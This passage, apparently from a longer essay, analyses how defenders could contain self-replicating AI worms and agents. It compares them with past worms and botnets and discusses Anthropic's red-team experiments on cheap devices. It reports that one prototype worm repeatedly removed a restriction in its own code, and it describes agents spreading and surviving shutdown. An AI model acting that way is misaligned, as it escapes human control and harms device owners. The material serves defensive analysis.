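Early in an outbreak, when a is close to zero, the worm spreads if K is greater than r and dies out if K is less than r. To stop Code Red I in July by clean-up alone, administrators would have had to clean each infected server within about 33 minutes on average.

A fault in one part of a worm can keep it from spreading widely. Code Red's first version, seen on 13 July, used the same exploit as the second, but a mistake in its random number generator made all its copies try the same sequences of addresses, so it never infected many machines. Somebody had to correct the code and release it again, and the corrected version appeared six days later. An agent that noticed the same problem might fix it during the outbreak. METR's original definition of autonomous replication included the ability to notice that a strategy is failing and switch to another.

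### One patch against several weaknesses

A worm with a single exploit cannot spread once everyone has fixed the flaw, because K falls to zero. Guan and colleagues contrast worms like WannaCry, which patching can halt, with their own prototype, which adapts its attack to each target. David Lie similarly says in Scientific American that AI worms do not depend on a single weakness.

Suppose a worm can use any of four weaknesses, and each machine has each weakness with probability 0.3, independently. Then 24% of machines (0.7⁴) have none of the weaknesses, and the other 76% are exposed. If the worm chooses its targets at random and all four weaknesses are equally quick to exploit, its early growth is proportional to the share of machines exposed.

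| Weaknesses patched on every machine | Machines still exposed | Reduction in early growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | |
| One | 66% | 14% |
| Two | 51% | 33% |
| Three | 30% | 61% |
| All four | 0% | 100% |

The first patch would have stopped a worm that could exploit only that weakness. Here it cuts growth by 14%, and most of the benefit comes from the last two patches.

A 14% cut can stop a worm that is spreading slowly, but not one that is spreading fast. If each infected machine infects 1.1 others before someone cleans it, the patch lowers that to 0.95 and the outbreak dies out. If each infects three others, the patch lowers that to 2.6 and the outbreak continues.

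The example probably overstates how much patching one weakness helps, because weaknesses tend to occur together. An owner who ignores one update has often ignored the rest. In the extreme case, the same 30% of machines have all four weaknesses, and patching any one weakness leaves all of those machines exposed through the other three.

None of this requires AI. Nimda had at least five ways to spread: a flaw in web servers, email attachments, shared folders, infected web pages, and back doors left by earlier worms. Once defenders had studied its code, they could have listed all of these routes. They can't do this for a worm that works out its attacks as it goes, and the Toronto worm could also use flaws published after its model's training. Removing a weakness still prevents the worm from exploiting it and makes its search for another longer.

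Some devices will never get the patch. Schneier points out in Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* that phones and computers have engineers who write fixes for new flaws, but many cheap connected devices do not. He says the way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy another.

### Seizing the control channel

A botnet's operators depend on their control channel, so police and security companies often target that channel instead of the infected machines. In January 2021, police forces in several countries seized the servers that controlled the Emotet botnet. The infected machines then connected to police servers, which sent them an update timed to uninstall Emotet on 25 April. The police therefore didn't have to find each machine's owner. Emotet returned that November, when criminals began rebuilding it with the help of another botnet,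 TrickBot.

WannaCry, a ransomware worm that spread around the world in May 2017, had a weakness that was even easier to exploit. Before doing anything else on a new machine, it tried to contact a long, meaningless domain name, and it quit if it got an answer. At first it got none, because nobody owned the domain. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who later criticised PROMPTFLUX, registered the name to track infections, and new copies of the worm began to shut down.

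People usually call this domain a kill switch. It was a condition in the program's code that an outsider could satisfy, not a control channel in the ordinary sense, because it carried no orders. Registering the domain did not decrypt anyone's files or fix the flaw, and copies that could not reach the domain kept running. Within days, altered versions appeared that checked a different domain or none. But registering it gave everyone else time to install the update.

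An agent would have a switch like this only if somebody built one in, and the agent might disable it. The Toronto worm several times removed a restriction written into its own code, although the containment outside its reach held. A developer would do better to put the switch somewhere the agent cannot edit, such as the provider's servers or the network.

If every copy plans for itself, there is no operator or command server to cut off. Defenders could still block messages between copies, so that one copy can't pass a password it finds to the others, or close an account that many copies use. These measures would slow the copies down, but each one could continue alone. Defenders would also lack the channel that made the Emotet operation so effective, which let them send every copy an instruction to remove itself. They might regain a little of this ability through prompt injection, by planting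 instructions on machines the copies are likely to enter, but it would be unwise to count on this working against every copy.

Real AI botnets might not be so decentralised. Michael Bailey, a botnet researcher at Georgia Tech, suggests in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that one might work more like a dropper. It would install a small coordination tool on most devices, and the tool would take instructions from elsewhere in the network. Defenders would then once again have a control channel to attack, though it might resemble Conficker's peer-to-peer network more than Emotet's servers.

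### Restarting a machine and deleting an agent

Slammer existed only in a computer's working memory, so a restart removed it. It often came back soon afterwards because the machine still had the flaw it exploited. For malware that saves itself to disk, a defender also has to find and delete the saved files. In both cases, the defender has one program to remove, and each machine is either infected or clean.

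With an agent, it is less clear what a defender should delete. Its notes, weights and accounts may be in three places, and what the agent loses depends on which of them the defender deletes.

| What the defender does | What the agent loses | What may be left |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts the machine | The running model and anything not yet saved | Everything on disk, including a script that starts the agent again |
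| Deletes the agent's saved notes | What it had learned, and any hostile prompt stored there | A working agent, which can start new notes |
| Deletes the weights | The ability to run its model on that machine | Copies elsewhere; an open-weight model that it can download again |
| Cancels its accounts and keys | Rented servers, stolen access, a provider's model | Copies that run on hijacked machines without an account |

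Deleting the notes is the right remedy for a self-replicating prompt, and the agent can then go back to work for its owner. AgentWorm, for example, was stored in a configuration file, and deleting its text from that file removes it. Deleting a rogue agent's notes would remove its experience but not its ability. Anthropic's researchers measured something close to this when they let copies of Qwen3.5-9B leave notes for their successors about what had worked. The first generation set up a model in 45% of attempts, and according to the Czech site volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, later generations managed 61% to 84%. Erasing the notes might return such a population to about 45%, which would slow it considerably without ending it.

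Cancelling accounts does the most damage to agents with few resources of their own. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers agents built on OpenClaw. Each consists of a small set of text files and relies on an outside model for its intelligence. Such an agent is easy to copy, but it depends more on outside resources than one that carries its own model weights. The post still predicts that these agents would be about as hard to shut down as computer viruses. That could be right if they can move between providers, since an agent that lost one account could then look for another.

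### Computing power

An agent that loses access to a model can't plan, so its need for computing power gives defenders a target they did not have with Slammer.

If the model belongs to a provider, the provider can refuse requests or close the account, as Google did with PROMPTFLUX. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic still considers replicators that rely on a provider a threat, because they could steal people's credentials and run on commercial services at the victims' expense. But a worm that runs an open-weight model on infected machines uses no commercial platform, and Guan and colleagues note that refusals and rate limits then do not apply.

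Developers could try to train open-weight models to refuse this kind of work, but Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models, told Engadget that nobody has a robust way to do so. In work with the research group FAR.AI, EquiStamp found that it could remove a model's safeguards with practically any method found through a web search.

The Toronto worm's weaker devices rely on infected computers with GPUs to run the model, and only five of the 33 machines in the test network stood in for such computers. In a company with a similar network, an administrator who disconnected those five would leave all the other copies unable to plan another attack, unless they could reach a model somewhere else. The copies would still be on their machines, with any passwords they had found. Slammer didn't depend on particular machines in this way, because any infected machine could do everything that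 any other could.

How long this advantage lasts depends on whether agents can do without powerful machines.

### Anthropic's experiments on household devices

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) comes from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. Its baseline is Kimwolf, a conventional botnet that, according to ETV Bharat, infected more than two million devices at its peak, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes. Some such boxes leave the factory with a debugging port open, so anyone who can reach the port can connect with little or no authentication.

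Zhou and Freeman bought 15 TV boxes for about $55 each to see whether such devices could run a useful model. No single box had enough memory for Gemma 4 26B, so they split the model across all 15. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text, often less than a word) per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. At that speed, a 1,000-token plan would take about 43 minutes to write.

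A botnet as large as Kimwolf, with two million hijacked devices, could hold roughly 133,000 copies of the model, or about one for every 15 devices. volny.centrum.cz reports that their total computing power would equal that of at most about 40 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly the number in five standard AI servers.

In another experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters, got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware it had not seen before. This adaptability matters because Mirai, a botnet of cameras and routers that attackers used in 2016 to disrupt much of the Internet, needed human work for each new type of processor. The result is good evidence of adaptability but weaker evidence about cheap devices. Tom's Hardware lists Macs, server processors and a high-end graphics card among the nine types, and most of these are far more powerful than a TV box.

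The last experiment covered the whole cycle on eight emulated Android devices in Google's cloud. Zhou and Freeman left the debugging port open without a password, so the agent did not have to break in. GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. The model has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device instead of copying itself. No other open-weight model in the tests completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

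Disconnecting the server that ran GLM-5.2 would have immediately stopped Zhou and Freeman's worm from spreading to further devices. The worm needed that server because, according to Tom's Hardware, the models that can reliably complete the process are still too large for the devices. Zhou and Freeman warn that the kind of worm they expect in the future would be hard to shut down because "there's no centralized point to shut off".

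Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will close this gap by the end of 2026. Canal told Engadget that he would have guessed mid-2027, but that Anthropic may know more than he does. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the post an interesting technical paper "with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thinks it reasonable to consider the scenario, but says nobody yet knows how likely it is. As of mid-October, no outside group had verified the results.

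Bailey also objects to the term "self-replicating", partly because a model spread over several devices is not a complete copy on any of them. Splitting a model this way also makes it fragile. Suppose defenders clean one box in ten at random. A group of 15 boxes would survive intact with probability 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%, so nearly four-fifths of the copies would break. The remaining boxes could form new groups if they could find each other and reload the missing slices, but moving multi-gigabyte files at their speed might take a long time. A smaller model that fitted on one device would not have this weakness.

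### Cleaning up faster than the worm spreads

Measures that would have been useless against Slammer may work against a slow worm. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infections to take days to double. Much of that time would be spent setting up a model on a new device. According to volny.centrum.cz, this step takes 28 to 51 hours for the smaller model they considered and 71 to 150 hours for the larger one.

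Anthropic suggests quarantine as one defence. An Internet provider tells a customer about an infection and restricts the connection to a short list of safe sites until the customer has dealt with it. The Russian technology site ixbt.com reports in *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) that this removed 92% of Mirai in 14 days. The figure presumably covers only the networks that providers quarantined, so it shows what the method can do where providers use it.

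At a steady rate, removing 92% in 14 days means halving the number of infections every 3.8 days. In the growth equation, clean-up at that rate would shrink a worm that otherwise doubled every five days, but one that doubled every two days would keep growing. If copying took only as long as setting up the model, and never failed, the number of copies would double every three to six days for the larger model and every one to two days for the smaller one. Quarantine at the Mirai rate might hold back the larger model, but probably not the smaller one unless many of its attempts to copy itself failed.

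Providers would first have to notice the infections. A copy has to deliver several gigabytes to each new device, which should be visible on a home connection. According to TechRadar, Anthropic thinks such a worm would have to give up stealth to spread quickly. It could stretch its transfers over weeks to avoid attention, but that would leave more time to quarantine infected devices.

Clean-up also has to continue for longer than the headline figure suggests. If providers stopped after two weeks with 8% of the infections left, the worm would need fewer than four doublings to recover, as long as the cleaned devices were still vulnerable. The United Kingdom has banned easily guessable default passwords on connected devices, which removes one route to reinfection, but only on newly sold products. Bailey told Engadget that the answer is ordinary security work such as patching, isolation and good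 passwords, because even a rogue agent would struggle against well-protected devices. Anthropic is less hopeful that such measures would eliminate replicators. The Irish Times quotes its advice to harden systems against them but also to prepare for a world in which "they are here to stay".
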